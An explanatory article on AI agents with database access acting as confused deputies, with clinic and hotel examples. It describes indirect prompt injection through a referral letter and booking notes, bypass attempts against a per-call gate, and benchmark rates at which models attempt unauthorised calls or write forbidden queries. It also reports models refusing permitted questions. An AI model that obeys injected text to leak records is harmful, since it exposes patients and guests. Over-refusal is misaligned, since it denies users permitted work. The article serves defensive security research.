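# AI agents with privileged database access as confused deputies that leak records

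## What is a confused deputy, and how does an AI agent become one?

A confused deputy is a program that ends up using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. This can happen while the program runs as written, without anyone breaking into it or stealing its password. The term comes from a 1988 essay about a compiler, and security engineers have since found the same fault in web browsers and file-transfer servers. They now find it in AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as a database query, and act on the results. Companies connect agents to records of customers, patients and staff, often through a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than to the person using it. If that account can read more than the person asking, the agent can become a confused deputy by retrieving records that the person isn't allowed to see.

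### A clinic with 10,000 files

Suppose a clinic keeps files on 10,000 patients and puts an AI assistant on its website to answer questions from patients who log in. The assistant queries the clinic's database through one service account. Because any patient might log in, that account's entitlement, the full set of records it may read, covers all 10,000 files. The entitlement of the patient using the assistant at the moment covers only file 4,812.

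Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorization determines whether they may do a particular thing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because one can fail without the other. A valid login can prove which agent sent a request without showing that the agent may carry it out for this person. Organisations write authorization rules in several ways. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to job roles, so that every receptionist can see the appointment book. Row-level security (RLS) is a rule inside the database that filters which rows each login can see, so that a patient with her own database login would get one row out of 10,000. Neither protects the clinic's records much if every question reaches the database under the assistant's login, because the role is then "assistant" and that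 login can see every row.

Now the patient asks what her last blood test showed. The application puts her question into the model's context (the text the model works from), along with descriptions of the available tools. One tool might take a file number and return the file. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and a value for the number. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model writes an answer from it. A common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, under which a server declares its tools and an agent's software discovers and calls them. Other products use text-to-SQL, in which the model turns the question into a complete query in SQL, the standard database language. The model then controls more of the request, because it specifies the table, columns and conditions as well as the number.

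In both designs, the model generates the values. It samples the file number from a distribution that depends on everything in the context, including any documents the agent has fetched. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Stochastic Deputy* that the user does not pick the number directly and that nothing derives it from her identity.

| Step | What passes along | Whose identity goes with it |
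|---|---|---|
| The patient logs in | A password, then a session | The patient's |
| The application sends her question to the model | A sentence | None; her session stays behind in the application |
| The model outputs a tool call or SQL query | A file number, or a whole query | None |
| Software runs it on the database | A query under the assistant's login | The service account's |
| The database returns rows | The contents of a file | The service account's |
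| The application displays the answer | Prose | The patient's |

Her identity is lost at the second step and used again only at the last, to determine whose screen shows the answer. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) contrasts this with a direct request between programs, which at least carries the caller's identity. Because a sentence doesn't carry that identity, a developer has to reattach it before the tool call runs. Longer chains make this harder. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that hands part of a job to a second agent, along with a partial description of the task and a credential that identifies the running software but not the user.

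Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem*, a demonstration by a security company, closely resembles the clinic example. Quarkslab built a small medical assistant, logged in as one patient and asked for another patient's history by number. The tool accepted any patient number, so the assistant returned the history. Quarkslab's fix was to change the tool so that it either refuses a number that differs from the logged-in user's or takes the number from the session instead of from the model. The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model that is long out of date, but the check was missing from the tool's code and would be missing whichever model was used.

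### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.

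The billing records were in that directory too, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer who had learned the file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission, not the customer's, and the compiler had its license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

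Hardy had trouble finding the line of code at fault. Rejecting any file outside the customer's own directory would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Rejecting every file in SYSX would have blocked people entitled to write there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. A special rule for (SYSX)BILL would have left the directory's other sensitive files unprotected. The code had been correct until someone added the license.

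Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer's and its own, and had no way to indicate which one applied to which file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use. Under the customer's authority, a request for (SYSX)BILL would have failed, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of permission had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file had also been growing all along, and the last time Hardy wrote them out, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

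An agent that leaks a record misuses its authority in the same way as Hardy's compiler, which destroyed a record by overwriting it. A leak takes one more step than an overwrite, because after the agent reads the record, the contents still have to reach somebody.

### Names without permissions

Hardy's story depends on ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro defined in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) as authority that a program exercises but does not select. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people. When a program opens a file on Unix, it gives the file's name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The clinic's database works the same way. A query for file 4,813 succeeds just as one for file 4,812 does, because the assistant's login is good for both.

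Ambient authority usually goes with access lists, which record who may use each resource. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. In a capability system, the people who installed the compiler would have given it a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would have supplied another for the debugging file. The customer in the story had no capability for the billing file, so typing its name would have had no effect. Hardy added that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists. He was an architect at the company behind KeyKOS, a capability system, so that claim deserves some caution.

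Miller and colleagues explain that access lists make the confusion hard to avoid because names and permissions are passed separately, so a program eventually combines a name from one party with a permission from another. Adding keys is not enough, because a program that tries each of its keys until one works is as easy to misuse as before. Combining the name and the permission in a single object helps more. For the clinic, that object would be a reference to file 4,812 that the website creates when the patient logs in and that works only for that session. No other file would open, whatever number the model output. Quarkslab's second fix, removing the number from the tool, achieves much of the same effect with ordinary code.

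The word "capability" has other uses in the literature on agents. In MCP, it means a feature that a client or server declares support for. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses "capability gating" to mean choosing which tools an agent can see. It contrasts this with per-call authorization, which checks outside the model whether a tool call with particular values is permissible for the principal (the person or program the request is made for). The clinic's assistant is useless without the file-reading tool, so only a per-call check can permit access to one of files 4,812 and 4,813 but not the other.

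Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack, though. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, and proved that capabilities do not guarantee it. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly names the target, as Hardy's customer did, but not every attack in which the attacker's input only influences which of the deputy's own references gets used. The restrictions they found that would close this gap leave a programming language too limited for almost any practical purpose. Their proofs cover writing data, not reading it, but the clinic's assistant has the same gap. If it holds 10,000 capabilities, one per file, and the patient's words determine which one it uses, she can get any file she likes.

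### The condition in symbols

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, writes the definition out in four parts. Let U be the user and D the deputy. A privilege (o, r) is an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(U) is the set of privileges the user has. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
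4. As a consequence of that request, D performs o on r.

In Hardy's story o is "write" and r is (SYSX)BILL. At the clinic o is "read" and r is somebody else's file.

Read literally, the four lines also cover legitimate behavior. The compiler's normal job included writing to (SYSX)STAT whenever a Tymshare customer ran it, even though customers had no permission to write to that file. Similarly, a patient may ask which appointments are free on Thursday, and the assistant can only work that out by reading other people's bookings. Gallo's model can allow this because Priv(U) may include operations that a user is entitled to cause as well as those she performs directly. The patient may cause the assistant to count free slots, but not to read out the names. This seems right, but the difficulty is then in writing down Priv(U), which could be a very long list for an agent that takes any question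 in ordinary language.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, March 2026) gives the example of an employee who logs in to a company's AI agent and asks for all employee salaries. The employee is not permitted to access the HR database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy, because it uses its own privileges when it should have been limited to the employee's. The failure is in authorization rather than authentication, since the employee's login was genuine.

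Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of "source authorization", which is slightly odd because elsewhere in the paper that property concerns whether an instruction came from an authenticated source, and the employee is an authenticated source. The example also treats the database as a single resource. Most employees may see their own payslip, so the pair (user, HR database) would have to be in R for some rows and out of it for others. The condition gives a usable answer only if r stands for an individual record, as it does at the clinic.

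### Two ways in

The patient who is entitled to file 4,812 but asks for 4,813 satisfies all four of Gallo's lines. She talks to the agent directly and may need only a plain request, which was enough in Quarkslab's first test. Stack Overflow describes attackers who took over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts largely by asking Meta's support assistant. If the asker also types text meant to override the developer's instructions, that is direct prompt injection. The asker can also be another program. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission passing its request to one that has it, and notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt.

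An attacker can also reach the records through another user's session. Suppose a doctor at the clinic, whose job entitles her to see all 10,000 files, asks the assistant to summarise a referral letter. An outsider has put text into the letter that tells the assistant to fetch other patients' files and send them somewhere. This is indirect prompt injection, and versions of it have worked against commercial products. Siu and colleagues count an instruction as an injection only if it comes from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An oven temperature in a recipe meets the first condition but not the second, because the user wants the assistant to follow it.

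The letter can work because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by marking the typed text so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens, and he thinks prompt injection may never be fully cured. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Baig and colleagues reach a similar view and apply it to Hardy's remedies, which assume a deputy that can tell an instruction from data. If a language model has two sets of permissions, the text in its context will influence which one it uses. Testing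 cannot show that the model will never go wrong, because any number of clean trials only puts a bound on how often it does.

If U is the doctor, Gallo's condition doesn't cover the letter. She may read every file, so there is no privilege she lacks and line 1 fails. If U is the letter's author, lines 1 and 2 hold, and so does the substance of line 4, because the fetch happened as a result of what the author wrote. Line 3 is in doubt because the author never logged in or addressed the assistant, and Gallo defines a request as a message passed between the parties that execute steps of the task. In the second way in, the agent is therefore a confused deputy only if writing text that it later reads counts as sending it a request.

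Papers disagree on how indirect prompt injection relates to the confused deputy. Siu and colleagues treat them as separate attacks. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy by injected content. Under that definition, the case of the employee who simply asks for salaries might not count. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as one kind of confused deputy, in which the agent follows untrusted text using the human user's authority.

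*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), from November, ties each effect to the lineage of the request that caused it, and Gallo's proposal uses the same idea. Every request starts with a chosen subset of the user's privileges, and no later step may exceed that subset. If the doctor's request began with only "read this letter", the agent may not fetch other files, whoever wrote the text telling it to. But the fetch is allowed, and the outsider's attack succeeds, if the request began with everything a doctor may read. Someone or something therefore has to turn her sentence into a narrow set of privileges. Surapani and colleagues regard that step as unsolved, because people give agents goals rather than lists of permitted operations.

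David C passes on a blunter rule, from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In effect, this treats the text's author as a requester. Once the assistant opens the letter, it has only the letter-writer's rights in the clinic's database, and the letter-writer has none. This simple rule would stop the leak, but the doctor could no longer have the assistant compare the letter with the patient's file in the same session, which is probably what she wanted it for.

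The wider sense of the term, which counts the letter's author as a requester, suits the study of leaks better, because in both cases the records go to a person with no right to them. But the two cases call for different defences. Checking whether the logged-in user is entitled to each file stops the patient but not the outsider who wrote the letter, because the doctor passes the check. The patient reads the stolen file in the assistant's answer on her own screen. The outsider can't see the doctor's screen, so he needs an exfiltration channel, a route by which the data leave the system and reach him, such as a tool that sends email.

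## Why do ordinary permission checks pass when records reach the wrong person?

The doctor who opened the referral letter would pass any check on her login, because her job entitles her to every file in the clinic. Many users of business software have similarly broad access. For example, a company that sells software to hotels may keep all its customers' records in one database, where each customer is a tenant and some users have rights over several tenants. Even if the software correctly checks every request from such a user's agent, it can still release records the user never asked for.

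### A request that names its hotel

Baig and colleagues, most of whom work for the operator of a hotel-management system, call the usual permission check "parameter-mediated authorization". The caller, a principal p, names a tenant t in the request. The service looks up E(p), the set of tenants p is entitled to access, and returns the tenant's rows, Rows(t), if t ∈ E(p). Otherwise it refuses the request.

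The check is sound if the program's code determines t for a given principal, an assumption programmers rarely write down. When a manager clicks on hotel 7 in an ordinary booking system, the page sends the number 7, regardless of what guests have typed in their booking notes. To make it send 9, an attacker would have to change the program or steal the manager's login. The service therefore only needs to reject callers who request a hotel they aren't allowed to access.

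When an agent makes the request, the premise fails. The model now generates t, so an outsider whose booking note or email it reads can influence the number without touching the code or the login. The check still keeps the agent out of hotels the manager has no rights to. But it no longer ensures that the rows come from the hotel she is working in. One successful injection can reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t ∈ E(p),

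which is every row of every tenant in the entitlement.

Suppose the manager is entitled to see records for 12 hotels, each with 5,000 guests, and she asks the agent about tonight's arrivals at hotel 7. In the booking system, her click could return at most 5,000 records. Through the agent, her question could expose the records of all 12 hotels, or 60,000 in total. For a manager with one hotel, the maximum is the same either way. Baig and colleagues report that most users of their system have small entitlements, so the extra risk comes mainly from the few with large ones.

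Nobody in this sequence has inserted a command into the database or evaded the check. The log may not help either, because the audit trail in Baig and colleagues' system records which tables a query touched but not which filter it applied. A query for the wrong hotel within the entitlement therefore looks the same as a correct one. When they tried the pattern on several models with an ordinary-sounding business pretext, the check accepted all 26 attempts by agents to read a second hotel's data.

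They counted each of those as a leak, which is a strict standard because the manager may read both hotels' records. The records reach the wrong person only if the agent takes a further step, such as putting hotel 9's guest records into a report for the owner of hotel 7 or sending them out through a channel such as email.

### Do the classical remedies still work?

Baig and colleagues call an agent in this position a stochastic deputy, and define it by three conditions that must all hold:

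1. Delegated authority. The deputy has authority over more resources than the request needs, and it selects which to use.
2. Non-deterministic selection. Nothing guarantees that the selection is correct. The same input may lead to different selections, and no proof ties them to what the requester is entitled to.
3. Channel confusion. Instructions and data arrive over one channel, so anyone who can place text where the deputy reads can compete with the principal's own instructions.

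Hardy's compiler met only the first condition. It did the same thing every time, and it took no instructions from the programs it compiled.

The second condition limits what testing can establish. An agent that resists 300 hostile requests in a row could still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 such requests. Randomness is probably the smaller part of the problem, though. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that a model set to give the same output for the same input can still take a prohibited action when an attacker changes the input.

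Baig and colleagues argue from the third condition that the classical remedies no longer suffice. This is convincing for Hardy's first remedy, in which the deputy chooses whose authority to use. It is too strong for capabilities, which still work if they take that choice away from the model. An agent that holds only a reference to hotel 7 does not have to judge which hotel to use. Baig and colleagues' own design removes the hotel number from the tool's inputs and takes the permitted hotels from a signed login credential. Later in the paper, they describe that step as the classical capability response applied to a tool's list of inputs.

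In 2016, Rajani and colleagues found a gap in capabilities that still affects an agent holding 12 references. Gallo (2026) reviews their result in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* and lists what an attacker may still control: a value the deputy uses, a branch its program takes, or some of its initial state. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, although none of the agent frameworks they reviewed enforces one all the way from the user to the tool. The 2016 proofs count against the claim that such a discipline rules out the confused deputy, unless each agent holds only the references its current request needs.

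Baig and colleagues' design does not by itself limit the agent to the hotel where the manager is working. Its formal goal is that every row returned in p's session belongs to some tenant in E(p). This is the same union as in the formula for reachable data, so a system can fully meet the goal while the agent reads records from all 12 hotels for a manager who is working in one. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the goal does not settle which of a user's tenants the agent may act for in a given session. Something outside the model has to tie the session to hotel 7, because the right hotel depends on what the manager is doing at the moment, and her entitlement doesn't contain that information.

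Gallo offers a stricter rule. If several events together cause another event, the later one may use only the authority that all of its causes carried:

C(e) ⊆ ⋂ C(c), over all immediate causes c of e,

where C is the set of privileges attached to an event. Suppose the manager's request carries the right to read hotel 7 and a guest's note carries no rights at all. A database read that both of them caused may then use no rights, and an injected fetch fails. So does ordinary work that depends on the note, unless someone has explicitly authorised the combination. The rule also needs a complete record of which events caused which. That is hard to supply for a language model, because it processes everything in its context together and software can't easily tell whether the note affected the call.

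### Tool lists and argument values

Capability gating, which limits the tools an agent can see, can't distinguish a request for hotel 7's records from one for hotel 9's, because the agent reads both with the same tool. A type check can't either, because both hotel numbers are well formed. Surapani and colleagues find a similar limit in the permission systems of the large cloud providers. Amazon's, for instance, can restrict which groups of actions an agent may call, but the service being called receives only the agent's identity, not the limits on the person who asked.

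Per-call authorization does look at the value. Its answer depends on what it compares the value with, as in this example of an agent working for the manager of hotels 1 to 12 while she is busy with hotel 7:

| The agent's call | Tool list only | Plus a check against her entitlement | Plus a check against her current task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bookings at hotel 7 | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Read bookings at hotel 9 | Runs | Runs | Refused |
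| Read bookings at hotel 40 | Runs | Refused | Refused |
| Use a payroll tool the agent wasn't given | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Parameter-mediated authorization is the check against her entitlement. It is a genuine per-call check, and it lets the agent read hotel 9.

Common agent software doesn't do even that much unless a developer adds the check. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, read the public source code of three toolkits to see what each does by default after a model outputs a tool call. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe, a payments company. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks the call if they don't match.

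LangChain looks up the tool the model named, generally checks that the input has the right shape, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably block it. Developers who want a human approval step have to set it up themselves. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error to the model but doesn't treat the event as a security matter. Stripe's toolkit has two coarse limits, a list of permitted actions and an access key with restricted scope. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplied.

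The audit examined defaults, and a developer can close the gap by writing the check, so the audit doesn't show how many companies have left it open. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, claimed no specific vulnerability in any of the products, and could not see what Stripe's remote server does. The people who write a general-purpose library can't know that a manager is working in hotel 7, and any default rule about values would be wrong for most of the library's users. But the library could block sensitive tools until the developer supplied a policy, and the audited versions didn't do that.

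### How often models attempt the call

A missing check matters only if models actually output bad calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models on injected text that asked for an unauthorised action and presented it as a step needed to finish the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at an average rate of 0.603, about 3.2 times the 0.189 average for the 15 flagship models. The test software blocked real effects, so these rates count only attempts, and no money moved.

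Individual models' scores varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and GLM-4.5-Air both scored 1.000, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.000. Some flagships also scored high, and the source gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. The wording of the injection had a large effect. In separate paired tests, GLM-4.7 attempted the action at a rate of 0.283 when the injection was crude and 1.000 when it fitted the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459. One author wrote all the paired scenarios, which were each a single turn long and delivered the injection in the same way.

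Price may also be a proxy for another factor. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, found that robustness varied substantially between model families of similar capability, and suggests that training methods may explain more of the difference than capability does. A company that pays for a flagship model therefore can't be sure of a low rate of successful attacks.

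### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and checks each call without using a language model. It first denies calls to any tool that its policy doesn't list, then compares restricted values, such as a payout account, with a list of approved ones. For payments, it checks that the amount is a finite number under a ceiling. Some tools also require an idempotency key, a one-time label that keeps a repeated request from running twice. ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every stage, and an error counts as a failure.

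The operator writes the policy, and no part of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, the text that corrupted a call could also corrupt the list of approved accounts. ScopeGate denies the same bad call whether it came from an injection or from a backdoor in the model's weights.

In the main demonstration, LangChain's default code ran a fixed tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system. ScopeGate denied the same call. Mellafe Zuvic then wrote 48 attempts to get past the gate, using altered spellings, invisible characters, wrong data types and malformed amounts, and none succeeded. An earlier version had failed one of these tests by accepting "not a number" as an amount, because a simple check for amounts above the ceiling doesn't catch that value. In another test, a GLM-5.2 model attacked the gate for 40 rounds and received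 the reason for each denial. Twenty-nine rounds produced unauthorised calls, all of which the gate denied. Nine produced malformed output, and two produced harmless calls, which the gate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a control test.

The gate's author wrote the 48 tests and repaired the gate after one of them exposed a flaw, so the repaired version's score of zero is not surprising. That score is better evidence that such a gate can be built in ordinary code than that nobody will bypass this one.

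All of these tests involved payments rather than reading records. In the payout demonstration, the approved list contained one merchant account, but a list for records has to change with the person asking, and often with the task. If a developer gave ScopeGate the manager's 12 hotels as its approved list, ScopeGate would let the agent read hotel 9, just as parameter-mediated authorization does. If the list contained only hotel 7, ScopeGate would refuse, but other software would have to know that she was working there. Text-to-SQL is harder still, because the value to check is a whole query. ScopeGate also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user, which is where the patient in the clinic example would read someone else's file.

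### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Web developers have largely solved a similar-looking problem, SQL injection. They mark typed text as data, mainly by using parameterised queries. The developer sends the database a fixed query with a blank, such as "find guests whose surname is ___", and supplies the surname separately.

A prompt has no separate slot for data. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to put the recruiter's instructions first, or try to detect injected commands. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He doubts that anyone will fully cure prompt injection, and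 he bases this on his argument about how models work, not on an experimental result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

Parameterised queries don't prevent the hotel 9 leak. The tool can safely insert the model's number into a valid query, but the number is wrong, so the database will return hotel 9's rows.

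David C advises assuming that an injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and limiting those tools with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. For the hotel agent, this means asking whether the company would give a login for 12 hotels to anyone who can write a booking note. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the job may not suit a language model. He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries. That would catch a request for hotel 40 but miss one for hotel 9, because the call for hotel 9 succeeds.

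By his account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL but few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches. If that history is a guide, the toolkits' defaults matter more than they might seem to, even though any competent developer can override them.

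### The case for calling these leaks missing access checks

Some of the best-known failures can be explained without this theory. Attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant, and Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection. In his view, Meta's mistake was connecting a chatbot to account recovery in a way that let it hand over an account in a single conversation. *ACaM* (2026), which describes an automated search for security flaws in agents, reports a confirmed insecure direct object reference in one agent, meaning that the program returned whatever record the caller named without checking the caller's right to it. The cause was an optional authentication check. The clinic assistant in Quarkslab's demonstration had the same kind of fault, and a few lines of ordinary code fixed it.

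Counts of such cases differ. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reviews 11 cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week test of autonomous agents by 20 researchers, and classes seven as failures of identity or authorization. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 real attacks on AI products and finds a missing check on requests in only three, but an improper flow of information in all 11. In one attack, injected text led a coding agent to read a file of secrets and send them out with a network command that the agent's developers had mistakenly exempted from human approval.

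Much of the gap comes from definitions. *aiAuthZ* counts any case in which a message, a document or another agent led to an action that no authorized person had requested, so its authorization failures include injected documents. The paper also proposes an authorization system, and a broad definition makes the case for one look stronger. Neither set of 11 is a random sample or focuses on databases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of record leaks comes from a missing check.

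The missing-check view explains the patient who asks for file 4,813 and gets it. A reviewer could have found that fault without knowing anything about language models, and the fix works whichever model the clinic uses. The view doesn't explain the cases of the hotel manager and the doctor, where the check was present and gave the right answer. In those cases, someone with no rights influenced the choice among records the user could access. David C's argument and the broken premise of parameter-mediated authorization apply here. *Delegation Without Trust* separates the same two problems for MCP. It cites measurements showing that authorization on deployed servers is often absent or misconfigured, then examines what the specification would leave uncovered if everyone implemented it correctly.

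*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews 17 categories of research and traces them to four root causes. It likewise lists the mixing of untrusted content with control input separately from authorization that software checks once and then relies on indefinitely. No category addresses more than two of the four causes. Even a complete fix for prompt injection would leave file 4,813 open to a plain request.

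## Can the model be relied on to refuse the wrong asker?

The easiest way for a developer to protect file 4,813 is to put the asker's role and permissions into the model's context and tell the model to refuse anything outside them. If nothing else checks the call, the records' safety depends entirely on the model refusing when it should. In tests on models from 2025 and earlier, the strongest models refused most forbidden requests, while some small models built for database work refused almost none.

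Most of these tests use text-to-SQL because software can check which tables and columns a query uses, whereas someone has to judge whether a prose answer about a patient revealed too much.

### How a refusal test works

Suppose a receptionist at the clinic may read patients' names and appointment times but not their diagnoses. The model receives the database schema (a list of the tables and columns), her permissions and her question. It should write a query if she asks how many patients are due on Thursday, but refuse if she asks which of them have diabetes. A query for the second question would return only names, but it would have to read the diagnoses to find the right ones.

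*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built a large test of this kind from three existing collections of questions. Spider's databases average 22 columns, BIRD's about 73 and LiveSQLBench's 96. LiveSQLBench imitates work inside companies and includes requests to change data. The three collections supplied 53 databases and 3,160 questions, each with a reference query that gives the right answer. Pairing every question with every role for its database produced 21,502 cases.

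A role's policy Π is a set of permitted combinations of table, column and operation. If Perm(Y\*) is the set of combinations that the reference query Y\* needs, the correct decision is

allow if Perm(Y\*) ⊆ Π, and deny otherwise.

The original collections had no roles, so a language model generated them. It inferred each database's likely purpose from the schema, proposed job roles, and gave each role permissions to suit its duties. Software rejected any set of roles that denied almost everything or almost nothing, or that contained two nearly identical roles. Four people with database and access-control experience reviewed the rest, and at least three had to approve each set. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed at the first attempt and 16 after one round of regeneration. The reviewers revised the other nine. They did not check the 21,502 decisions, which a program derived from the reference queries.

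Fei and colleagues also added broad administrator roles with randomly chosen columns. These roles account for 40% to 44% of the cases in each collection and are less realistic than the job roles, but they make little difference to the strongest models' scores. Without them, GPT-5's violation rate on Spider falls from 2.6% to 2.5%.

Three of the measures matter most here, and they don't share a denominator:

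- The violation rate is the share of all cases in which the model wrote a query when it should have refused, or wrote one that went outside the role's permissions.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of all cases in which the model refused a permitted question.
- Safe execution accuracy is the share of permitted questions for which the model wrote a query that stayed within the permissions and returned the right result.

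Suppose a test has 100 cases, 65 of which call for refusal. If a model answers 10 of those 65 and uses a forbidden column in one of the other 35, its violation rate is 11%. If it also refuses two permitted questions, its over-refusal rate is 2%. If it answers 21 of the 35 correctly and within the rules, its safe execution accuracy is 60%. A model that never refused would have a violation rate of at least 65% on this test.

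### What the models did

Each model answered every question five times, each time for a randomly chosen role. These are the average violation rates, in percent:

| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases that call for refusal | 47 | 65 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
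| DeepSeek V3.2, coder version | 33.6 | 49.9 | 45.2 |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 |

Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model specialised in SQL, has about the same rates as a model that never refuses. Yet its safe execution accuracy on Spider was 76.3%, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5. A company that chose a model by how well it writes queries could easily pick one that ignores permissions.

GPT-5's violation rates are higher as a share of the cases that called for refusal. If all its violations fell in those cases, it failed to refuse roughly 6% of them on Spider, 16% on BIRD and 23% on LiveSQLBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fewer violations on LiveSQLBench, but its refusals of permitted questions made up 8.6% of all cases. About a quarter of the cases were permitted, so it refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

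These tests cover columns and operations, but not rows. The patient who asks for file 4,813 may be requesting columns they are allowed to read, but in someone else's row. Fei and colleagues tested row rules in a small trial of 298 cases from five Spider databases. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 2.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 2.8%, but both refused permitted questions in more than 9% of cases. The coder version of DeepSeek V3.2 had a violation rate of 50.3%. The trial is too small to show whether rows are easier or harder for a model to protect than columns.

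### Harder questions

Violation rates rise with the difficulty of the question. On BIRD, GPT-5's rate is 9.4% for simple questions, 11.2% for moderate ones and 13.3% for challenging ones. Fei and colleagues conclude that models under a heavier load tend to write a query rather than obey the policy. They also find that violations increase with the number of tables a query has to join.

Much of the rise in violation rates with difficulty occurs because more of the hard questions call for refusal. A harder question usually needs more columns, so any given role is more likely to lack access to one of them. Llama3-SQLCoder-8b shows how large this effect is. It refused fewer than 0.1% of the forbidden questions on BIRD, so its violation rate is close to the maximum possible, and that rate rises from 61% to 68% to 81% across the same three levels. As a share of that maximum, GPT-5's rate is nearly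 flat at 15%, 16% and 16%. The share for the coder version of DeepSeek V3.2 climbs from 72% to 86%, so difficulty does seem to weaken that model's refusals.

The differences between the collections are harder to dismiss. GPT-5 failed on a much larger share of forbidden cases in LiveSQLBench than in Spider, and LiveSQLBench's long schemas are probably closer to those of a large company.

### Violations that use only permitted columns

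This benchmark can count a query as a violation even when the user is allowed to read everything it returns. If the receptionist asks which of Thursday's patients have diabetes and the model writes a query that lists all of Thursday's patients, that is a violation because the model should have refused.

Fei and colleagues break down the violations on BIRD for five models. GPT-5-mini averaged 194 violations in 1,534 questions, or 12.7%. In 126 of them, the query used only permitted columns. In 69, or 4.5% of all questions, the query tried to read a real but forbidden column. Snowflake-R1-7b tried to read forbidden columns in 589 of its 998 violations, a much larger share.

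This breakdown comes from an experiment on an obvious precaution, which is to leave forbidden columns out of the schema the model sees. For four of the five models, the violation rate fell by 4 to 13 percentage points. For GPT-5-mini, it rose from 12.7% to 26.8%:

| GPT-5-mini on BIRD, average per 1,534 questions | Full schema | Forbidden columns hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Query used only permitted columns but should have been a refusal | 126 | 266 |
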